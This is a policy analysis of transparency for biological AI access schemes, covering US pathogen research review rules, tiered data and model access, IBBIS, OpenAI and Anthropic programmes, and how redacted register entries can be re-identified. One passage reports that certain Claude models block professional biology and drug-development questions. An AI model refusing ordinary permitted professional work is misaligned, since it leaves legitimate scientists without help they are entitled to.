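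NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the select agents and toxins covered by the dual-use policies. Only four projects went to the department-level review of pandemic pathogens. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a study of a listed toxin may have nothing to do with pandemics. But they give some idea of how much higher-risk research never reaches the level of review at which ASPR publishes an account of individual projects.

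The agencies gave GAO various reasons for not publishing more:

| Agency | What officials told GAO |
|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | Nothing requires the agency to publish this information |
| NIH | Its website already describes review criteria and procedures |
| ASPR | Its website already has some information, but it would support publishing general information about risk reviews |
| CDC | It would also support this, but agencies should consider the complexity of the research and security risks |

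Only the CDC's security concern bears on information hazards, and it is not very specific. GAO's examples are proprietary and private information. No official is recorded as arguing that publishing a total, or a general description of precautions, would help someone make a weapon. ASPR and CDC officials themselves suggested publishing the number of proposals reviewed and the number rejected because of risk.

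The Food and Drug Administration's answer may matter more for an enclave. The agency said it had never refused funding or approval for pathogen research because of the risks, so it had no refusals to hide. It did not disclose information because nobody had told it to. An enclave's staff will probably do the same if their funding agreement doesn't cover publication.

GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects, while taking security into account. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be transparent about the scope of such research once a new government policy was in place. GAO argues that publication would increase public trust, based on general principles of good oversight and HHS's own statements about openness, but cites no study of how people respond to such information.

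Publishing totals would be better than publishing nothing, and it carries little risk. It would not allow the kind of scrutiny that UK Biobank's list did, because readers would have no applicant names to look up.

### The executive order and the July 2026 policy

The policy that HHS was waiting for began with Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write new rules. According to GAO, one of the order's aims is to improve public transparency.

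The order came close to requiring a public register of dangerous pathogen research. Institutions with federal funding were to report their dangerous gain-of-function research, including work that others had funded, as far as the law allowed. The reporting system was to give the public information about the research programmes and awards involved, including those the government had stopped, without compromising national security or legitimate intellectual property.

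The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, does not create one. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or evade immunity, if the result could have serious consequences for society. A proposal that might fall into this category goes to a new independent review body, which advises the funding agency on whether it does. The main documents go to different readers:

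| Information | Who receives it under the policy | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statements on whether flagged proposals could be dangerous | Funding agency, review body, White House budget office | Nothing required |
| Full risk assessment and plan for reducing risk | Funding agency and review body | Nothing required |
| The review body's recommendations | Funding agency | An annual report, with exceptions |
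| Names of the reviewers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Potentially dangerous work without federal money, at institutions that receive such money for other research | The institution's main federal funder, which reports to the White House | Nothing required |
| List of foreign "entities of concern" | Funding agencies and institutions | Published "as appropriate" |

The policy requires more disclosure about reviewers than the 2017 system did. The review body must "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify who should receive this information. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the body "public-facing", so the names seem meant to be published, which would settle one of the complaints from 2019.

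The annual report is weaker than what the order requested. The order called for information about programmes and awards, but the policy requires a report on recommendations, which could range from a page of totals to a description of each case. The report must exclude information that "might compromise" national security or the safety and security of research, along with confidential business information, sensitive information about individuals, and intellectual property. Officials can justify removing far more under this standard than under NIH's rule for biosafety committees, which may redact only what would "directly compromise" security.

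Research without federal funding has almost disappeared from public view. Institutions that receive federal life-science money for other work must report it once a year, but the government will treat the reports as proprietary business information "as appropriate". Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. According to a footnote, privately funded research is left to an interagency working group, and stopping all of it would need a new law. This is a serious gap for an enclave, whose register might be the first public sign of such work.

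#### Refusals can be more hazardous than approvals

The policy reverses the argument, made by critics of health data registers, that refusals should be published because they show whether a committee ever rejects a project. A report on the new body's recommendations could show this, as ASPR's account of the unfunded fourth project already does.

A detailed list of refusals would be more hazardous than a detailed list of approvals. The body decides whether a proposal counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so a refusal means it has judged that the experiment aims to make a pathogen more dangerous in one of the listed ways, would do so, or has a substantial risk of doing so. That judgment would give an attacker a very strong signal that the experiment is feasible. An approval means that the experts expect the project, perhaps after changes, to avoid those outcomes. Publishing only the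 number of refusals would show that the body sometimes refuses while revealing almost nothing useful to an attacker.

An enclave's committee would approve work on hazardous data because the work is worthwhile and the precautions are good enough, so approval would not mean that a project is harmless. Both of the committee's lists could draw attention to dangerous topics.

#### Information hazards in the policy

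The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as substantially negative effects on areas such as public health, agriculture or national security, which "could include an information hazard". Scientists must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they assess a proposal, and their plans for reducing risk can include early disclosure to journals and restrictions on sharing information.

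An experiment published in 2001 shows the kind of problem this might cover. Researchers modified mousepox, a mouse virus, and produced a strain that could overcome vaccines and existing immunity. The strain did not threaten people, but a paper cited by GAO describes the resulting fear that terrorists could apply the published techniques to smallpox.

The U.S. Government policy applies this thinking mainly to the research and its findings. It gives no separate guidance on whether a project's title, or a reviewer's reasons for rejecting the project, could be an information hazard. The general exceptions for the annual report would let officials withhold such details, but officials would have to decide which ones to withhold.

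Universities could also receive conflicting instructions. Under the July policy, institutions are to avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the security of research, while NIH tells their biosafety committees to post the scientist's name and the organism. NIH kept the ban on redacting names in the draft template it published a month after the policy, so it evidently does not think that security requires anonymity for scientists. An institution that disagreed would have to rely on the exception for direct harm to security.

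#### Implementation by late 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their own review committees.

NIH announced in July that research it had already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* (2026) still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. Neither NIH's guidance nor a list of the review body's members seems to have appeared by then. The policy gives agency heads 180 days to adapt the rules to their missions, so some may be working toward the January date.

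The draft biosafety policy, also unfinished, is meant to replace the existing guidelines on genetic engineering (NIH, 2026). According to Harvard Medical School, it would extend oversight to a broader range of biohazard research. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November. Until NIH finishes, the existing rule on posting minutes still applies, but its template remains optional.

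### Computational research and the enclave

Most projects in a biological AI enclave would be purely computational, and the July policy largely does not restrict such work. Such research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The exemption expressly includes developing models and software and using them to design novel forms of biological agents. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions AI's risks without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments.

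The policy does not prohibit a virologist from training a model on existing measurements to predict immune escape. Using the model to design a variant that escapes immunity better than any natural strain is still purely computational work. The policy applies once she proposes to make that variant in a laboratory, because she would be modifying a biological agent in one of the seven listed ways.

She would still have some paperwork, because the U.S. Government policy defines life-science research broadly enough to include bioinformatics, and institutions with federal funding must check all their life-science research against the policy's definitions. For a federal grant, she would have to state in writing whether the project qualifies as dangerous or potentially dangerous, and she would presumably answer no. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these negative answers each year, but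 it would not ordinarily assess her proposal or mention it in the annual report.

Her project would probably not appear in a biosafety committee's minutes either. The template has fields for needles, vaccinations and animal housing, but none for a dataset or an AI model. The laboratory that made the original measurements may well have appeared in its own university's minutes, since it worked with genetically modified viruses. Someone could therefore read about the experiments that produced Dataset D, and possibly learn the name of Agent X, but find no official record of the model that a different team later trained on the results.

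This weakens the case for secrecy in one respect. If the minutes already name the agent and the scientist who measured Property Y, an enclave gains little by leaving them out of its register. It also means the enclave's access committee may be the only body that reviews the virologist's model before she builds it. If the operator publishes nothing, the public will have no record of that decision.

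The exception for entities of concern does apply to the enclave. The government will not fund life-science research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern, even if the work is purely computational. An operator with federally funded users would therefore have to know where and for whom each of them works. Funding agencies must check the names and affiliations of key personnel, and scientists must report any changes during the project.

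If the government publishes its list of these entities, outsiders could do part of the same check using the institutions' names and approval dates in an enclave's register.

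## What do access schemes for biological AI tell the public about their users?

The July policy does not regulate most computational research, so whoever holds a hazardous dataset or a powerful biological model usually decides who may use it. The holder may be an enclave, a funder, a nonprofit or an AI company. Under most existing and proposed access schemes, the public can learn what an applicant has to prove, but much less about who applied and what the operator decided.

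### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into levels by what an AI model could learn from it. Each level adds security measures to those of the level below.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access control | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None; monitoring optional | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, a log of users' intentions |
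| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden identifiers in the data |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the use | Trusted research environment, decoys |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

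The BDL names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. Data from a high-containment laboratory could belong at BDL-0 if a model would learn nothing dangerous from them.

BDL-3 is the first level that involves approval of a particular use. At the two levels below, an operator would know who its users were and might log their intended uses, but would have no approved projects to list in a register. The paper does not explain what pre-screening at BDL-4 involves.

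How much data the controls should cover is also unsettled. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough. Wider controls would bring more ordinary projects into the enclave, so a project's listing in the register would be a weaker sign that its topic is dangerous. But more scientists would need permission for their work.

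Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing saves lives during an outbreak. There would also be much less reason to hide earlier projects on that pathogen, since everyone would already be paying attention to it.

The argument for using a trusted research environment for the top two levels is that a provider loses control of data once it sends out a copy. The provider can hide an identifier in the file to trace a leak, but current identifiers may not survive editing. A trusted research environment avoids this problem but still requires trust in its staff. Some hardware can hide data even from system administrators, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data masked throughout a research project.

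They cite OpenSAFELY as a working example, alongside the SAIL Databank's platform in Britain and two American systems, and mention that some environments keep a public log of every job. They do not include such a log in their controls for any level or specify who may see an enclave's approvals. The companion article in *Science* also uses OpenSAFELY and the NIH's All of Us health database as precedents. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, the article cites them to show that tiered access is feasible and familiar to scientists. That argument concerns security controls and does not draw on OpenSAFELY's practice of publishing its projects.

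### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that assign data to levels by pathogen family, the properties an experiment measures and the quantity of data. Lead scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying types of experiment. If Congress moved too slowly, the NIH could issue a first version of the rules.

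The rules would have to be public for scientists to follow them. A precise rule naming viral families and properties would draw some attention to them, as the public list of select agents does.

The proposal is clearer about who classifies data than about who approves users. It calls for applicants to get quick answers and a right to appeal to a neutral body. This is partly a response to the NIH's genetic data committees, which some scientists suspect of blocking unpopular research.

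An appeal helps the person who was refused, but it doesn't show anyone else how the system works. The paper's first principle is that the rules should treat like cases alike. To argue that the board broke this principle, a refused scientist must point to a similar project that it approved, and without some record of approvals she may not know that one exists.

The proposal also calls for Congress to fund a secure platform that small laboratories could use, with user fees supporting its running costs. That grant would be an obvious place to require a public register, but the proposal does not include this requirement.

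### Risk levels for AI tools

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, apply a similar idea to finished models. They define four levels of risk and recommend checks on anyone who wants to download the full model:

- **Level 1, very low risk.** A model that predicts whether proteins will interact would be open to everyone.
- **Level 2, low risk.** A general model trained on sequences from many forms of life, but never validated in experiments, would be available to people with a working email address or telephone number and a believable affiliation.
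- **Level 3, medium risk.** One example is a model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to evade existing immunity, but probably would not work for other viruses. Users would also need a reason for access. The operator might call them or check government identification, and look for publications or other evidence that they belong to the scientific community.
- **Level 4, high risk.** An example is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements of what different variants do. Users would need a specific project. The operator would verify the plans by checking grant documents, confirming the institution's support or contacting a colleague who knows the work.

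The virologist's model of immune escape would probably be at level 4. She could instead keep the model on her own server and let people send it queries through an application programming interface (API). Carter and Butchello relax the checks by one level in that case, because the host can watch for unusual queries and cut a user off. Users would then need a reason to query a level 4 model, but only a legitimate identity to query a level 3 model.

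An operator following the framework would verify a specific project only when someone wanted to download a level 4 model. A register of approved projects would therefore leave out everyone who used the same model through an API, and they might be most of its users. A useful register would also have to list users and their stated reasons for using the model.

The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. It does not test whether the checks would stop a determined impostor. *Know your scientist* adapts the identity checks that banks use against money laundering. It also relies heavily on institutions to vouch for their researchers, but adds monitoring of each user's behaviour over time. It notes that companies could introduce institutional checks through their terms of service without waiting for a law. Such schemes are quick to set up, but no law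 obliges the operator to publish anything about them.

### Publishing criteria without publishing users

Carter and Butchello say platforms should use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" to judge users. They do not recommend that platforms publish who met the criteria, what those people are working on or how many others failed.

Published criteria are most useful to applicants. A scientist can find out which documents to prepare, and if the operator rejects her for something that isn't on the list, she has grounds to complain. Outsiders can object to a criterion that looks unfair, but they cannot see whether the operator follows the criteria.

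UK Biobank publishes both its access procedures and a list of projects. Carter and Butchello note that the procedures restrict access to "bona fide researchers". Campaigners discovered that the approved applicants included an AI company with two employees only because the list was public.

The gap is wider when the criteria leave room for judgement, as these do. An applicant without an institutional email address can instead offer a "reasonable explanation" of their affiliation. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that decisions will ultimately depend on "the good-faith judgments of those making the decisions". This flexibility is deliberate and mostly sensible, because rigid rules would exclude many legitimate scientists. But suppose two small start-ups offer equally good explanations and the operator approves only the one whose founder it knows. Both decisions would fit the published criteria,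 so only a record of the decisions could reveal the favouritism.

One small foundation in the case studies shares datasets for training biological AI with partners who ask by email. It has not felt a need for formal checks because it has mostly worked with people it already knows. This is practical for a small organisation, but a stranger has no obvious way to find out whether they would be given access.

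### The Paraphrase Project

The best-documented scheme for sharing dangerous biological information with selected people began with the discovery of a flaw in DNA screening software. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check orders for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and with David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington, on a case study for a workshop. They found that the software missed many harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned.

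According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council brought the paper to the workshop and advised the researchers not to distribute it. They kept the finding confidential and worked for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to measure and correct the weakness. In later tests, the improved software caught nearly all of the potentially hazardous sequences. Nobody made the proteins, so the number that would have been toxic is unknown.

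The researchers then had to decide what to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts discussions with government agencies and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted full disclosure so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The journal *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, because the team wanted to prevent malicious people from replicating the work.

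*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025 after accepting a compromise under which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS divides them into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that forbids them to disclose what they receive.

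Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. IBBIS can declassify material when the danger subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

#### Who gets approved

Microsoft's account explains what applicants must submit, and The Tech describes decisions made person by person. Neither mentions a public list of people whom IBBIS has approved or refused, and neither indicates how many people the committee has admitted. Microsoft's account also omits the number of requests and the names of the committee's members.

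Secrecy about the users is harder to justify than secrecy about the data. The paper in *Science* already disclosed that the weakness existed, so a list of approved researchers would draw little new attention to it. The list could still help a thief by showing who might have a copy of the sensitive files, but that risk does not justify withholding the number of approvals and refusals.

The scheme also has a conflict of interest that more disclosure could ease. Scientists normally check a published study by trying to reproduce it, but to check this one fully, a sceptic needs permission from IBBIS, which Microsoft has funded to guard the results of Microsoft's research. There is no sign that IBBIS has turned away a critic. Publishing the number of refusals, with general reasons, would make it easier for IBBIS to show that it hasn't.

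The endowment may also slightly reduce outside scrutiny. It protects the scheme from budget cuts, which matters because the data could stay dangerous for decades. But a body that has to renew a grant must regularly explain how it has used the money and whom it has served, and a permanently funded scheme has to do so less often.

### What running schemes disclose

OpenAI offers biologists several ways to get more capable or less restricted models. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, to select enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). On its *Request access* page, OpenAI asks applicants for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong security, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety. Applicants also undergo a government identity check.

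A second programme gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's mainline models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Customers may use the programme only for the activities in their approved application, and must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI therefore holds a record of each customer's identity and purpose, which is most of the information needed for a register entry.

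The criteria for a third route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, are much vaguer. The program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety and the intended use.

The table shows what the public descriptions of these schemes and IBBIS's scheme include. "No" means the description omits the item, though the operator may have published it elsewhere.

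| Scheme | Criteria | User names | Number of users | Users' purposes | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBBIS, Paraphrase Project data | Yes, in outline | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind preview | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Yes | No | No | Permitted types only | No |
| OpenAI, special access | General terms only | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense and government access | General terms only | Some | No | For named partners | No |

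#### Partners in a press release

The exception in the last row is OpenAI, which named several organisations and described their work when it announced Rosalind Biodefense and wider government access on 29 May 2026. Fourth Eon Biosecurity was testing GPT-Rosalind in software that screens DNA orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how AI could help design treatments and vaccines for emerging biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to screen mutant enzymes faster, partly to study new biological threats. OpenAI was also extending access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

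Each description gives an institution, a model and a purpose, so it resembles a short register entry. OpenAI evidently thought it was safe to disclose this much about these partners, even though some of the work concerns biological threats. This is evidence that some institutions with access to powerful biological models can be named safely. It is weaker evidence about an enclave's most sensitive projects, since OpenAI chose partners whose work is defensive and described that work in general terms.

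A press release also cannot replace a register, because the company chooses which users to mention and has an incentive to pick those that make the programme look good. It would be unlikely to mention a customer like the two-person company on UK Biobank's list. The announcement does not state the total number of users, so readers cannot tell what share of them it covers.

#### CEPI and Anthropic

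CEPI also plans to be an operator. Carter and Butchello report that it has committed to a platform offering broad and equitable access to its own biological AI tools, but they do not describe what CEPI would tell the public about the platform's users. One of their unnamed case studies closely matches CEPI, three of whose staff contributed to the report. The organisation in that case study funds vaccine work by international partners and expects users from all over the world, whom it will have to vet "in some way". It was still working out its approach, so it could decide what to publish about its users before admitting any.

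Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company's Claude Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because of their potential for misuse. For now, most biologists have to use its Opus-class models. Anthropic is working with the US government on a programme that would give life-science professionals access to its Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants.

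Anthropic has been more forthcoming about people it stopped. On 10 September 2026 it published a report on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company blocked the scientists (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The report covers existing users, not rejected applicants, so it can't replace a count of refusals. But it shows that a company can tell the public about misuse on its own service. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law provides the same protection.

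### Why operators keep quiet

OpenAI's application pages do not explain why they contain no list of users. Security is one possible reason, because a list of customers would show a thief whose accounts to steal. OpenAI treats account theft as a risk, since it requires customers to guard against insiders and compromised accounts. A list of institutions would help a thief much less than a list of individuals, particularly if the institution is a large university where thousands of people work.

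Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold information about some users. Carter and Butchello note that drug companies guard their data and tools closely. This supports withholding the purpose of a commercial project or delaying its publication, but it does little to justify withholding information about a publicly funded laboratory.

Privacy is the third, and one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may hesitate even to identify themselves to a platform.

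Operators also restrict access for reasons unrelated to biosecurity, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applies. The small foundation that shares training datasets removes known pathogen and toxin sequences before sharing them, and restricts access mainly so that the scientists who produced the data can publish papers or file patents first. This secrecy is legitimate, but calling it a defence against bioterrorism would be misleading. Such confusion would be less likely if operators published their reason for withholding each type of information.

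Some developers might gain from publishing figures about their users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* says that university promotion committees reward openly released software and would see little merit in a model behind access controls. The paper warns that academics may therefore ignore the NTI framework, especially since they would also have to pay for hosting. A public count of approved users could give academics evidence of their model's use to show these committees, though nobody appears to have tested whether it would help.

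### Who might be left out

Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about unfair exclusion. Checks of legitimacy tend to disadvantage people at newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A scientist in a recently founded laboratory may have no institutional email, few publications and no biosafety office to vouch for her, even if her project is as sound as anyone's. One interviewee wanted a person, not just software, to review such applications. Another asked for free or cheap access for every legitimate user.

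An institution can apply to OpenAI's special access programme only if it has a service agreement and an account representative. This favours existing customers over equally careful institutions that are not customers. OpenAI may have good practical reasons to start with customers it knows, and its other access routes have public application forms.

Approved users have little protection against losing access. Under the terms of Trusted Access for Biology, OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. A company needs to act quickly when it suspects someone is designing a pathogen, but the terms do not provide for an appeal, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider essential for a government-run system.

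Governments can also introduce favouritism. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration. The concern was cybersecurity, not biology. OpenAI expected to make the model more widely available within weeks, and objected to this kind of approval becoming "the long-term default". Anthropic is setting up its life-science programme with the same government. If officials help choose the participants, a refused applicant may not know whether the company or the government decided.

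Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that international users could find it difficult to join a platform run by a US national laboratory, however good its security. Neither foreign scientists nor the operator could settle an argument about unfair treatment without figures. If the operator published how many people from each region applied and how many it approved, it would at least have to explain any large difference between regions. Such a difference would not prove bias, because applications can differ in quality. Publishing figures for a region with only two or three applicants might also make individuals identifiable.

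## Which parts of a register entry can be withheld without emptying it?

An operator that considers a full register too risky can leave fields out of each entry, publish only totals, delay publication, or restrict who can read the register. Each option keeps the register useful for some purposes and prevents some of the ways it could lead to harm.

| Way to publish less | What the public can still do | What becomes harder for an attacker |
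|---|---|---|
| Leave out scientists' names | Judge institutions and purposes | Harassing, recruiting or hacking particular people |
| Leave out the topic | See who has access and which institutions get the most | Picking a promising line of work |
| Publish only totals | See how much work goes on and how often the committee refuses | Learning about any single project |
| Publish late | Audit past decisions | Stealing an account that is still open |
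| Restrict the readers | Examine entries, if willing to follow the rules | Searching anonymously or copying the whole list |

None of these ways of withholding information works if a reader can find the missing facts elsewhere. Governments have tried versions of them for animal experiments, chemical plants, surveillance and biological defence, and outsiders have sometimes uncovered what was withheld.

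### Scientists' names

Names seem the easiest field to drop, because the UK health sector's minimum entry already omits them and scientists have some reason to fear exposure. People who had spoken publicly about COVID-19 report the highest rates of harassment. Royan, Pendergrast and colleagues (2023) surveyed 359 physicians, biomedical scientists and trainees in the United States for *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and 228 (64%) reported harassment over public comments they had made about the pandemic.

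*Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse* cites that result alongside a 2021 survey of 321 scientists by the journal *Nature*. More than two-thirds of the scientists had bad experiences after giving interviews or posting about the pandemic. Of the 321, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats.

Surveys of researchers in general find less harassment. Blümel and Brandt's *Patterns of attacks against scholars in Germany*, based on 2,600 responses, reports that most researchers had experienced no severe attacks, though people in some fields may face a higher risk of threats. Elephant in the Lab's *When scientists are targeted what helps* describes a representative study in which 30% of researchers had experienced some form of harassment. It adds that many scientists who were attacked became more active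 in public.

None of these surveys covered registers. The respondents with the worst experiences had joined a bitter public argument, which is very different from appearing in a list, and people who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond. The results give fair support for protecting scientists whose subject is already controversial, which would include some virologists, but little support for anonymity across a whole enclave.

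Researchers may also need protection from politicians and government funders. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, which covers 2020 to 2023, records a motorist who tried to run an official off the road, but it also records harassment by elected politicians. The interviewee who told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves was similarly concerned that their research interests could make them "a target of funding cuts or intimidation". Leaving names off a public list would protect these scientists from strangers, but not from a government funder that can ask the operator for the names.

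If a register withholds applicants' names, readers can't check whether an applicant has published with a member of the access committee or advises the company paying for the project. As long as the register lists institutions, they can still see whether a committee member's own university keeps winning approval and whether a few famous institutions get most of the access. The arguments about insurers' and Chinese applicants' access to UK Biobank were about organisations, so critics hardly needed the names of individual scientists.

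An operator could make up part of the loss by reporting, for each approval, how many committee members declared a conflict and withdrew. Readers would have to trust the count, but it would reveal nothing about the science, and it would cover ties such as friendship or marriage that no outsider could find by looking up a name.

### Anonymous summaries of animal experiments

European rules on animal experiments also withhold the institution's identity. Applicants must write a plain-language summary of the project, which the authorities publish once they have approved the work. Article 43 of the EU's directive on laboratory animals, *Non-technical project summaries*, requires the summary to be anonymous and to omit the names and addresses of "the user and its personnel". Britain has kept anonymous summaries since leaving the EU.

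The summaries contain a good deal of science. One in the Home Office's *Non technical summaries for project licenses granted in 2026* (2026) says the researchers want to engineer immune cells that can safely treat a wider range of cancers. Readers learn why the work needs animals but not who is doing it.

This arrangement suits a field where the danger comes from people who hate the work. In 2005, Times Higher Education's *Forgo anonymity, scientists told* reported that few animal researchers would speak publicly because they feared violence from extremists. A biological AI enclave has nearly the opposite problem, since the topics in its register may help an attacker more than the names. An operator that copied the animal research model would publish the topics, which are the most hazardous part of each entry, and hide the names, which UK Biobank's critics used most.

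The summaries also vary in quality. In *Non-technical project summaries (accessible)*, a presentation for the committee that advises the government on animal research, Bruce (2024) points out that the public and MPs normally see nothing else about a project. Some summaries run to about 30 pages. One from 2019 answered a question about using fewer animals with a statistical calculation about collagen in rats' livers. Bruce says that applicants have little incentive to write well, and anonymity may make this worse, because readers cannot tell who wrote a bad summary.

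Cruelty Free International's *Levels of animal suffering continue to be poorly reported* adds that fewer than half of the British and German summaries fully describe the harm the animals are likely to suffer. The group campaigns against animal testing and its staff helped write the study, so it had an interest in finding fault. Bruce thought the sections on harm were generally better than the rest.

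#### How readers recover the institution

The anonymity is weak, partly because universities have decided not to rely on it. Durham University's *Non-Technical Summaries* lists the titles of its nine current licences with the month of approval, and refers readers to the Home Office website for the summaries. The University of Cambridge posts redacted copies of its own summaries. Anyone can match these to the official summaries in a few minutes.

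If a university does not disclose that a project is its own, a reader can try to identify it by elimination. In May 2025 somebody used Britain's freedom of information law to send the University of East Anglia an anonymous project summary about signalling in the brain. The person asked whether the university held the licence and, if so, whether its researchers had used the forced swim test, a controversial experiment in which rodents have to swim in a container they cannot leave. The university replied in *FOI_25-139 Non technical summary related to animal testing* (2025) that it did not hold the licence. That ruled out one candidate, and anybody who asked every university with a neuroscience department the same question might be left with a single name.

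Many institutions now identify themselves voluntarily. Understanding Animal Research's *Ten organisations carried out half of all animal research in Great Britain* (2026) counts 69 organisations that published their figures for 2025. Ten of them carried out 53% of the country's 2.5 million procedures. Readers could not discover that concentration from anonymous summaries, and similar information about an enclave would show whether it favoured a few institutions.

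Nobody appears to have measured whether the anonymous summaries prevented any attacks. But dozens of institutions evidently now consider it safe to be named alongside work that once drew violent threats. Their figures do not identify individual scientists, so this is stronger evidence for naming institutions than for naming people.

### Tracing one redacted entry

The same matching could work on an enclave, as in this invented example. Suppose an enclave has approved 40 projects at 12 institutions: eight universities, two companies and two government laboratories. The operator publishes a list of the institutions and a separate list of the projects with all names removed. One entry describes a publicly funded university project that uses machine learning to predict a property of a respiratory virus's surface protein. The committee approved it between April and June for a two-year term.

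| What the reader consults | Institutions that still fit |
|---|---|
| The operator's list of institutions | 12 |
| The word "university" in the entry | 8 |
| University websites, to see who studies respiratory viruses | 5 |
| A public grant database, for a current grant that combines respiratory viruses with machine learning | 2 |
| The same database, for a two-year grant that began between April and June | 1 |

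Before opening the grant database, the reader has a one in five chance of guessing the right candidate. The database rules out the other four and gives the lead scientist's name, so the redaction fails to protect the person. If the grant summary also names the virus that the operator called only "respiratory", the redaction fails to protect the topic as well.

The operator could make the entry less specific. If it gave the year of approval instead of the quarter and left out the length of the project, two universities would still match the entry. If it also left out machine learning, the number might rise to four, because four of the five have some grant for work on respiratory viruses. If it removed "respiratory" too, all eight might match. The entry would then describe a university project on a viral protein, which tells the public almost nothing.

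Privacy researchers use the term k-anonymity for a rule that every published record must fit at least *k* candidates. Under such a rule, an operator could withhold any entry that fits fewer than, say, four institutions, or make it less specific. The operator would have to search grants, papers and staff pages before counting, since an attacker would search them too. In the example, the redacted entry fits five institutions if the operator checks only university websites, but a wider search leaves only one, so the entry fails the test. The operator would also have to repeat the search, because a grant that appears next year could identify an entry published today.

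How much an entry reveals depends on what the reader already knows. In the example, an entry marked "company" could belong to either of two companies, but each knows its own projects and can therefore identify the other's.

If the register replaced each institution's name with a fixed code, readers could see that Institution 7 had nine of the 40 projects, which would be useful evidence of favouritism. But a reader who identified Institution 7 from one project would then know which other eight projects were there. A separate table giving the number of projects at each named institution would show the same concentration without tying the institution to particular entries.

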